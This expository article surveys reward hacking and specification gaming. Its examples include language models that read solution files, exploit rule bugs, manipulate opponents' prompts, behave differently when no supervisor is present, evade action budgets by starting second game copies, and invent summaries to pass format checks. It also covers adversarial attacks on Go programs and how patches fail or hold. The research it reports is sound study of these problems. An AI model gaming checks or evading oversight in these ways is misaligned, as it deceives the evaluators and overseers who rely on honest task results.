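Box surfing shows how the remedies differ. To fix the simulation, a designer has to know that agents can push themselves without touching the ground. Allowing them to push only on the ground would stop the exploit, but a seeker on top of a box or ramp could then no longer walk and might be unable to climb into shelters. A narrower fix would stop agents from moving while they hold the box they are standing on. The designer therefore needs to understand both the fault and the legitimate play that depends on the same code.

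A designer can penalise surfing without knowing why it works. Software must be able to detect it, and the penalty must outweigh the reward for catching hiders, just as Gran Turismo Sophy's off-track penalty had to outweigh the gain from cutting corners. The agents would still surf while learning not to.

To veto the move, a person has to recognise it in time and know a safe substitute, such as letting go of the box. They don't need an explanation or a precise definition of the move.

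| Remedy | What the designer needs beforehand | What the designer can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the simulation | The cause of the fault, and what else depends on it | An estimate of how much reward the exploit brings |
| Penalise the act | A test that software can run, and the most the act could earn | The cause |
| Human veto | A person who can recognise the act in time, and a safe substitute | The cause, a written definition and the size of the reward |
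| Look-ahead veto | A definition of the forbidden state, and an emulator or accurate model | The route by which the agent would get there |

A human veto requires the least advance knowledge, because the overseer can object to behavior nobody had listed. But the overseer has to be watching when it happens. Box surfing appeared after 380 million episodes, or about 91 billion steps. Saunders and colleagues think a person could work at a tenth of a second per step at best, and at that speed watching all the steps would take about 290 years.

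Designers of simulations can instead watch a sample of games and fix the exploits they find, since an exploit in a simulation harms nobody. But they can fix an exploit only after the agent has found it. Krakovna and colleagues write that the false assumptions behind such exploits are often details that "simply never occurred to the designer".

A penalty can cover some of these unknown cases if it applies to a result rather than a method. The −10 penalty for leaving the play area applies however an agent gets out, even through wall faults that nobody has discovered. But it applies only to agents, so hiders could still push a ramp out through the wall while staying inside.

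## Language models as players

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and many can also read images. It can try a game it has never practised because its training text describes doors, enemies and often the game itself. But it may take seconds to choose a move, each reply costs money, and it can sometimes read the files around the game. Designers have therefore had to rethink pausing and time limits. They can also now prevent some unwanted behaviour by telling the model in plain words what they don't want.

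### From screenshot to button press

A language model produces text, so it needs another program, called a harness, to press the buttons. The harness runs the game and sends the model a screenshot with a description of the controls. The model replies with a command such as "press A". The harness carries it out and sends the model a new screenshot, along with other recent screenshots and any notes the model saved.

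*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tested models this way on ten games from the 1990s, including *Doom II*, *Kirby's Dream Land* and three secret games. Most of the games run in real time. Often an enemy had moved by the time a model replied, so the command no longer made sense.

The researchers therefore made VideoGameBench Lite, which freezes the game while the model prepares each reply, so that the test measures planning without reaction speed. The harness does the pausing, unlike in *Tetris*, where Murphy's program paused the game to escape a loss. The ordinary VideoGameBench leaves the pause button available, and the instructions for *Kirby's Dream Land* mention it. A model could get the same thinking time by ending each sequence of commands with START. The designers would then have to decide whether that was a loophole or good play.

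The pause helped less than the main scores suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best models in the 2025 test, completed 0.48% of the full benchmark and 1.6% of Lite. Both figures come from reaching the same checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through *Kirby's Dream Land*, averaged over ten games in the full benchmark and three test games in Lite.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated by hand how far the models got between checkpoints. On the three Lite games, GPT-4o's average progress was about 1.2% without the pause and 2.0% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 2.0% without it and 2.2% with it. Each model played each game once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

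### Ending a stuck run

The models received no reward during play, so they had no score loop to exploit, but they still got stuck. In a *Legend of Zelda* game, they located the exit at the bottom of the screen but kept pressing "down" without lining the character up with the door. In *Doom II*, GPT-4o overwrote its notes on where it had been and walked back and forth between the same areas.

VideoGameBench normally allows 20 times the length of a recorded walkthrough, which is more than 226 hours for *Pokémon Crystal*. To save money, Zhang and colleagues ended their own runs earlier if the model:

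- quit the emulator or locked the game
- lost all its lives or, failing that, lost more than three times in the same place
- saw exactly the same screen for more than 100 steps
- lost without damaging any enemies
- spent $30, or about 2,000 steps, without reaching a new checkpoint

The 100-step rule is a stuck timer. The model could see only the last 20 steps, so the researchers thought it had little chance of recovering after 100 identical screens. The rule doesn't catch loops in which the screen keeps changing, like the one in *Doom II*, but the $30 rule does.

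The $30 rule can also stop a model that is playing well but slowly. The only checkpoint in *Civilization* is winning the whole game, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's run there ended at exactly $30. In *Pokémon Crystal*, the expert in the walkthrough takes about 54 minutes to get from the first checkpoint to the second. To cover that distance in 2,000 steps, a model would need to average more than a second and a half of the expert's progress per step.

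### Charging for actions in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general intelligence, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test consists of 135 puzzle games that the foundation's own studio invented. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. Nothing moves until the player acts, so pausing has no purpose.

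With unlimited moves, a program could sometimes win by trying everything. In a preview competition in 2025, the two best entries explored as many actions as they could to find a winning combination. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark scores players by their number of actions partly to penalise such searches. The foundation also keeps 110 of the games private. A program can score 100% on the 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves, much as the Brute replayed its best sequences in Atari games.

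The standard for each level comes from people playing the game for the first time, so it includes the moves they spent working out the rules. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current formula for a completed level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An equation in *ARC-AGI-3* instead caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the paper's text agrees with the documentation. Only commands that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason and run code on the side without adding to its action count.

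Rodionov (2026) explains in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that a player can press RESET at any time, but this restarts only the current level and counts as an action. Restarting does not erase the actions already taken.

Suppose people need 20 actions for a level. An agent presses keys to see what they do, falls into a trap after 14 actions, resets, and then completes the level in 25. Its total is 14 + 1 + 25 = 40, so it scores (20/40)² = 25%. Without the square, it would have scored 50%. Other totals give:

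| Agent's actions | Human actions / agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 115% (400% without the cap) |
| 19 | 1.05 | 111% |
| 20 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 4% |
| More than 100 | | 0%, because the run has been cut off |

The cutoff in the last row is five times the number of actions a human takes. The foundation introduced it because a full test of one model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It says the effect on scores is negligible, since a level finished later would earn less than 4%.

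That reasoning considers each level separately, but a player must finish one level to reach the next, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first. Suppose an agent takes 120 actions on a first level that takes people 20, but would match people on the other four. It would score about 94% without a cutoff, and 0% if the cutoff ends the whole game. The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial, which makes such a case less likely.

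### Objections and a new human baseline

Critics objected that the scoring favored people over models. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of about ten testers finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which only 145 (42%) ended with the whole game solved. The human baseline for each level also excludes everyone who failed to complete that level.

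Another objection was that squaring the ratio and giving later levels more weight made the score uninformative for weaker players. At launch, the four models on the official leaderboard scored between 0.10% and 0.50%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The cap also hides differences between players who are better than people. If people need 20 actions, a player who needs 18 already gets the maximum.

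Critics also disliked the official test's minimal harness. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another. The foundation concluded that such harnesses contain strategies for particular games and do not carry over to new ones, and it put their results on a separate leaderboard.

The foundation changed the baseline, which was originally the second-best player on each level. At least one level forced players to make an early choice before they could know the shortest route, so an unlucky choice could ruin a score meant to measure reasoning. The new baseline is the median among players who completed the level. If the number of those players is even, it is the slower of the middle two.

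Suppose five people complete a level in 12, 15, 20, 26 and 40 actions, and an agent needs 30. The agent's score is (15/30)² = 25% under the old baseline and (20/30)² = 44% under the new one. ARC Prize also raised the maximum for a level from 100% to 115%, so that very efficient play on some levels can make up for weak play on another. It reports that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

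### GPT-6 Astra and the meaning of a low count

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the 55 private games used to test commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes this result to a harness that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, its best score was 62.7%. ARC Prize now reports results with both harnesses, which partly answers the complaint about the standard one.

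With its reasoning preserved and its effort set to maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they could solve the games. It now says this is still true of brute-force methods, but that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as people once it understands a game's rules.

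Action counts can therefore still reveal a program that tries everything in the game itself, but they no longer separate leading models from people. They also don't measure brute-force search outside the game. In another harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own models of the games, along with search programs and planners. These programs can try thousands of routes in a simulated copy of the game and then play only the best one. A low count shows that the model learned the rules from little experience, but not how much it searched afterwards.

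Rodionov found similar efficiency on the public games. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a working model of each game and check it against past observations, it completed every level with fewer than half the actions of the human baseline. These games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, so its training data may have included them.

Early versions of the harness also let agents get around the action budget. An agent could find out which game it was playing, search the web, or start a second copy of the game and practise there without its moves counting. One agent apparently started a second copy. Rodionov hid the games' names, turned off web search and blocked second copies.

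### A cap based on the shortest solution

A designer can base the action limit on the shortest solution instead of on human play. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, from November 2026, sets a cap of 3L + 10 actions, where L is the number of actions in the shortest solution. If the shortest solution takes 8 actions and first-time players take 20, this cap allows 34 actions, while ARC-AGI-3's human-based cutoff allows 100.

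The tighter cap leaves less room for exploration, but it suits a test in which the language model reads the game's code in advance, then writes a program or neural network to play unseen levels. Programs by the four strongest models solved 97–100% of these episodes, so the cap rarely stopped a competent player.

The added 10 actions matter most on short levels. A level that takes at least 2 actions to solve has a cap of 16, eight times the minimum, while one that takes at least 50 has a cap of 160, or 3.2 times the minimum. An agent earns nothing extra for using fewer actions than the cap allows, so it has no reason to risk failure to save a few moves.

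This method needs a program that can find the shortest solution to every level, and the study had one for each of its 20 private games. ARC-AGI-3 can be scored without such a program, but that requires paying about ten people to try each game.

### Planted loopholes in text games

Language models can also use files or software outside the game, and researchers have seen them exploit chess software instead of winning by ordinary play. Such cases are hard to count because a person or another model usually has to read the record of each game. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) instead planted loopholes whose use software can detect.

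They used 21 text games from the TextArena collection and gave the model access to a mock file system. In the 13 single-player games, one file contains the solution. Five of these games also have a bug in their rules, and the model can read the faulty code. In *Tower of Hanoi*, for example, the bug allows a large disk on top of a smaller one. In the eight two-player games, one file contains the opponent's instructions, and another lets the model insert text into what its opponent reads. The model is told to follow the rules of the game, but not whether it may open other files.

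The table shows how often each model used a planted loophole at least once in a run of three games.

| Model | Read the solution | Used the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Inserted text for opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6% | 40% | 26.5% | 2.9% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12% | 50% | 28.6% | 0% | 22.7% |
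| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 40% | 31.4% | 2.9% | 19.0% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 16.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |

A model's behaviour with one loophole is a poor predictor of its behaviour with another. Gemma 4, for example, never read the solution but used the bug in 36% of runs. Some of these cases may be accidents. A weak player might put a large disk on a small one by mistake, and the software would still count it as a hack. A model might also open a file while exploring the available files.

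Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of *Wordle* in a row while remembering the earlier games. The models often played several games before they first read the file containing the solution, but after that they almost always did it again. The researchers take this as evidence of deliberate exploitation, though the models may also have repeated the hack because they no longer had to search for the file. Either way, a designer could prevent most repeat hacks by ending the run at the first one.

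Models also used the loopholes more often on harder versions of the puzzles, such as *Wordle* with fewer guesses or *Tower of Hanoi* with more disks. This held for most of the models and games in that experiment.

### The safety gridworlds revisited

A model can also game the reward without touching any files. The AI Safety Gridworlds, published in 2017, are small grid games that test for this. Some of them give the agent an observed reward and track a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the games into text for language models.

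In *Boat Race*, the agent earns observed reward by entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the goal is to complete laps. GPT-5-mini spent the end of one 50-step episode stepping on and off the same arrow tile. Its written reasoning described this back-and-forth movement, but the model continued. It averaged a hidden reward of 12.7, compared with 48.4 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which drove laps.

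Some of the failures may have been misunderstandings, because the instructions did not mention laps. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0. This closed more than half the gap with the Thinking version, which received no such instruction, though they emphasise that the Instruct model still did worse. Without the instruction, the Instruct model's observed reward was −19.9, so it was playing badly by both measures rather than gaming the reward.

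Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the observed reward, and these settled into the loop between two squares. The two largest of these ended with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. The model that drove laps had an observed reward of 24.1, so racing earned only slightly more than looping during training. The smaller models could already read the grid and find the nearest reward, so they settled on the loop before ever completing a lap.

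In another gridworld, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. A model encouraged to explore chose the shortcut later, but still chose it. Showing the model ten of its past steps instead of two made no difference.

In *Island Navigation*, most of the trained models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode. They seemed to mistake the water for the goal. Each step subtracted 1 point, so an early death scored better than wandering without finding the goal, as it did for the snake that ran into a wall. In one of three runs, the largest model learned to reach the goal instead.

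### Instructions and permission to give up

Roth and colleagues tested whether instructions could stop the hacking. They gave five models either the rules of the game alone, an instruction to follow the rules, or an explicit ban on hacking and unintended behaviour. Stricter wording reduced hacking in all five models, but even the ban did not end it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked less under this kind of pressure.

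In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) studied similar guards in eight settings outside games, including coding, sales and data entry. In the data-entry task, one file that should describe an article to summarise is empty. The grading program checks only the answer's format, so a model can pass by inventing a summary.

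In separate tests, researchers told models not to exploit particular features of a task and allowed them to give up if they couldn't do it. Both measures substantially reduced specification gaming, but neither eliminated it. Permission to give up may help because it gives models an honest alternative when a task is impossible. This would fit the results from TextArena, where models also hacked more when the puzzles were harder.

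A model that is allowed to give up may still game the task, however. In the coding tasks, one test expects a wrong answer, so a correct program cannot pass every test. The standard instructions allowed models to stop without submitting anything, yet the easier version of this task had one of the highest rates of gaming in the study. Permission to give up could also lead a model to abandon a task it could have completed.

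An instruction about a particular feature works only if the designer already knows about the loophole. The way models are trained can also work against such instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. In every pair, the model with this extra training gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often.

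## Why closing one loophole can leave others open

A patch or an instruction blocks only the behaviour its author thought to mention. Eurisko won a second tournament after the organisers had banned its best tricks, and the timer that ended idle Atari games did not stop agents that kept collecting the same bonus. Some researchers expect such failures whenever designers forbid one behaviour at a time. Others reply that many patches keep working. Experiments with Go programs, simulated regulations and language models give each side some support.

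### The nearest option still allowed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, calls this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an undated page on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, explains it with a thought experiment. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. As the AI becomes more capable, it plans to give them heroin. The programmers add a penalty for heroin, so it plans to use cocaine. They penalise every drug on a list of banned drugs, and it plans to invent a new one. When they penalise any drugging by machines, it plans to pay people to do it. Each new plan differs just enough to avoid the latest penalty, because whatever made the first plan score well also makes similar plans score well.

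The racing boat shows the same thing with numbers. Suppose it has four plans:

| Plan | Return |
|---|---|
| Circle in the first lagoon | 9.5 |
| Circle in a second lagoon | 9.1 |
| Turn back and forth over one target | 8.0 |
| Finish the race | 6.7 |

If the designer bans circling in the first lagoon, the boat moves to the second. It finishes the race only after the designer has found and banned all three loops.

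Arbital lists three conditions for the problem to recur: the program searches for whatever scores best, it has too many options for anyone to list, and the designer cannot define exactly what they want. Tic-tac-toe does not meet the second condition, because a designer who bans the centre square can check the other eight and be sure that none of them serves the same purpose. Chess has more positions than anyone can check, but it does not meet the third condition. The designer can define checkmate exactly, so they do not need a growing list of patches to describe good play.

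The first exploit is a surprise because the agent searches more strategies than the designer considered. The designer thinks of several ways to earn a reward, sees that the highest-scoring one is good, and approves the reward, but the agent finds another that scores higher. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* gives the example of a 2009 talk in which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an AI for finding better ways to compress its observations. He expected this to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could score more by building a device that encrypts a long row of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. With the key, data that had looked random would compress to almost nothing.

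Arbital's suggested remedy is to list what the program may do instead of what it may not do. The Sonic benchmark's list of eight button combinations is a small example. Listing approved strategies would be much harder than listing buttons, and it would exclude discoveries such as AlphaGo's Move 37.

Game designers build systems that maximise one thing and add penalties for bad solutions. Gran Turismo Sophy's reward, for example, was mainly progress around the track, with penalties for the shortcuts its designers wanted to prevent. In a comment on the first page, a reader who is apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that such a system "looks totally doomed", but doubts that sensible people would build one.

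### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

A designer might hope to find a reward that leaves nothing to exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They compare a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the agent trains on. J(π) is the average return of a policy π. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

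J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot always cleans the same set of rooms.

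That second result changes if the robot can act at random:

| Policy | Proxy (attic and bedroom) | True reward (all three rooms) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic and kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the attic and bedroom 60% of the time, otherwise nothing | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The proxy ranks the second policy above the first, but the owner would prefer the first. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable, meaning it never reverses the true ranking of two policies, only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward or gives them all the same score.

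The proof is simplest for an agent that can choose at random between two policies at the start of each episode and then keep to its choice. If the proxy and the true reward have no best policy in common, or no worst policy in common, they are hackable. Otherwise, both rewards can be rescaled so that the shared worst policy scores 0 and the shared best policy scores 1. Suppose some policy scores 0.7 on the true reward and 0.5 on the proxy. An agent that follows the best policy in 60% of episodes and the worst policy in the rest scores 0.6 on both. This mixture scores higher than the original policy on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so the pair is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if every policy has the same score on both scales.

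The result still holds if the agent considers only policies that score nearly as well as the best, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. Removing a button doesn't change this, because the agent can still choose among the remaining buttons with infinitely many combinations of probabilities. If the agent is limited to a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but a designer would need to know the true reward to identify it.

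The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Its definition of hackability is also very strict, since one obscure pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable. Training is unlikely to produce the robot that cleans two rooms 60% of the time, because cleaning them every time scores higher on the proxy and is better for the owner. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. They conclude that designers have to limit the available policies, limit the amount of optimisation, or use methods that do not optimise a reward.

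*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser definition of hacking. It starts with a reference policy, such as ordinary human play, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise together. Hacking occurs only if the policy that is best for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method produces rewards that cannot be hacked in this sense. The guarantee is modest, since an agent can meet it by only matching the reference policy.

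### The passing trick in Go

Experiments in Go directly test what happens after a patch. An opponent program searches for exploits, and the designers patch the Go program it plays against.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play, like AlphaZero. They trained an attacker on games against a fixed copy of KataGo and let the attacker query KataGo's neural network to predict its replies.

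The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means KataGo chose each move directly from its network. The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It claimed one corner and left scattered stones in the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, which ended the game. KataGo could have captured the scattered stones, but the Tromp–Taylor rules still counted them as alive, so KataGo did not score the territory around them, while the attacker scored its corner in full. The attacker lost to human amateurs, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo rather than learned to play Go well.

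Wang and colleagues patched this by hand, allowing KataGo to pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay inside its own territory and that territory was safe even if KataGo kept passing. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The patched program was only slightly weaker, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one.

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and the attacker found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search. It won 95.7% when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how much it looks ahead. KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at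 that setting. Even with 10 million visits per move, the unpatched KataGo lost 72% of 50 games.

The ring attack beat the unpatched program just as reliably, so the patch had not created the weakness. The ring attack was also not a close variant of the earlier one. This supports the general claim that when one exploit is blocked, a search finds another, but not the claim that it finds the closest alternative.

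The second exploit also took far more computation to develop. Training the passing attacker took 20.4 GPU days (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for one day), while training the ring attacker took 2,223, about 109 times as many. The patch accounts for only part of the increase, because some of the ring attacker's training went into beating KataGo with search, which the passing attacker could barely do.

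### Three defences against the ring attack

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, had 0.08% of the program's practice games start from positions with a ring attack under way. The resulting network, using 32 visits per move, won all 50 games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU days. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games against the network, even with the network using 4,096 visits per move. Testing the network only against the original attacker would not have revealed this remaining weakness.

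Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- **Practice positions.** They attacked later KataGo networks, which had practised for longer on a growing collection of ring positions.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** They trained KataGo against an attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds.
- **A different network.** KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small patches, which might explain why it misjudged large rings. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly.

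The table shows how often new attackers won. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary for general readers.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | New ring | 65,536 | 27% |
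| Practice positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The two-stone gift was the only attack that did not use a ring. KataGo gave up two stones for no reason, and its play relied on taking one back. But the ban on recreating an earlier position, which guards against stalling, blocked the recapture, and the attacker used the delay to revive a group of dead stones.

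Yudkowsky's description fits the ring attacks better than it fits the change from passing to rings. The ring attacks differed in the size of the ring or the stones inside it, and people found them all about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the versions it had practised but not the general idea, which amateurs pick up easily. The transformer also lost, so the original type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to correct a mistake they share.

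The defences did make attacks harder. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. The newly trained attacker almost stopped winning once the defender searched more deeply, whereas the original ring attack had still worked at 10 million search visits. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, if someone finds a way to produce them with less computing.

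A later experiment outside games had a similar result. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an agent to fool a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut successful attacks on its main weak point by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. A new agent then found another weak point, which accounted for most of the attacks that still succeeded.

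### A new patch for every exploit

Liu, Mou and colleagues automated the whole cycle of exploit and repair in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026). Their SocioHack benchmark contains 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 come from real regulations with later amendments removed, 20 contain planted loopholes, and the other 20 retell those planted cases in invented worlds. One system based on real regulations rewards a traveller for reaching a destination as cheaply as possible under an airline's conditions.

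Each round works as follows:

1. A language model reads the rules, the scoring system and all patches so far, and writes several plans. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes.
2. A second language model acts as the simulator. It translates each plan into actions, works out their effects and calculates a score.
3. A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing. Other plans earn more if they outscore the rest of the group, with a further bonus for beating the best score so far.
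4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model to favour the better plans.
5. The system writes a patch against each successful exploit and adds it to the instructions for the next round.

Most runs lasted 10 rounds. Liu and colleagues extended five of them to 100:

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
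| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The model kept finding loopholes throughout the 100 rounds. Liu and colleagues blame patches that targeted the wording of an exploit but not its mechanism. In the drug patent and credit card runs, the model adapted its plans to the wording and kept using the same trick. Suppose a card pays a bonus to every new customer, and a patch forbids opening two accounts in the same month. A customer who opens one account on the first day of every month obeys the patch and still collects a bonus each time. Paying the bonus only once per person would remove the incentive for both plans.

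Higher penalties did not solve this, because a plan that avoids the penalised outcome loses nothing, however large the penalty is. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring system by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones.

The continued rise is less alarming than it sounds, because a running total of loopholes cannot fall. Scores did fall, with three of the five runs reaching their best score within the first 13 rounds and later exploits generally worth less. By the last round, the pass rate was zero in four runs, which suggests that the patches were rejecting every plan. They may have rejected honest plans too, but Liu and colleagues do not report how much legitimate activity the patched rules still allowed.

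It is also unclear how many of the loopholes were real. One winning airline plan recommends hidden-city ticketing, which means buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and leaving at the stopover. It also recommends booking early, which is an ordinary way to save money. A language model used as a judge matched this one plan to nine of the ten historical amendments. Its judgments agreed with those of human reviewers on 93 of 100 sample pairs, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may give broad plans too much credit.

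The experiment is also limited because language models simulate the institutions and write the patches, and a human rule-maker might more often repair the mechanism. Liu and colleagues did not test human review or formal checking of the rules. They present their results as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a measure of the damage it would do in the real world.

### Patches that hold

The ban on early passing in Go was a successful patch. None of the attacks that Tseng and colleagues reported in 2024 relied on the passing trick. The researchers could patch that exploit by hand but not the ring attack, according to their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Passing is a single action, and a program can calculate exactly when it is safe, whereas a ring takes several moves to build and can form in a vast number of ways. The two cases match Arbital's distinction between options a designer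 can check completely and options nobody can list.

Many repairs to video games remove the feature that the agent could exploit. An agent that cannot press the Start button cannot use it to pause, however long it trains. The *StarCraft II* designers likewise removed the built-in player's help completely.

Even a failed patch gives the designer an example of what to prevent. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a forum post, proposes that an agent should learn the general rule behind its patches. If designers tell a cleaning robot not to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, it should learn not to break any vases. One commenter argued that neural networks would tend to do this anyway, since "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about colours. Another replied that the simplest rule is sometimes the wrong one. If people reward a robot by pressing a button, "get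 the button pressed" is simpler than any description of what they want.

KataGo's practice positions amount to a test of this proposal, and the results are discouraging. The network learned to defend against the many rings it trained on, but a slightly different ring still beat it. A language model may generalise better from patches because it already has a concept of a vase.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides stronger evidence for patching. The benchmark gives language models practical tasks, such as searching logs or speeding up a program, and records whether they take shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, but instead it copied the answers from a file left over from the grading system. When Thaman removed access to the file, the model did the task honestly.

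Thaman tested four such measures on 13 models, separately and together:

| Measure | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Checks that the model completed each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Grading outside the model's reach, with strict format checks | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The models completed 83.2% of tasks without the measures and 82.8% with all four, a difference that could be due to chance. Each measure alone reduced total exploitation, so the models did not always replace a blocked exploit with another. The four together did slightly better than the roughly 1.3% that would remain if they worked independently.

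However, these models never trained in the hardened environment. The experiment measures what a model does when a familiar shortcut is closed, whereas the Go attackers and Liu and colleagues' model kept learning after each repair. Thaman also found that all 13 models used exploits more often when the honest solution took more work. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from zero to 1.8%, and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and Thaman expects hardening to help less as models improve.

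### Testing rules before release

In automated playtesting, designers have programs play a game to find loopholes and other faults before people depend on it. The attacks on KataGo suggest that such testing can find weaknesses people miss. KataGo had been public since 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it regularly, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before their attacks. Their first attacker found the passing trick with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. They ran this test after KataGo's release, but its developer could have run the same one earlier.

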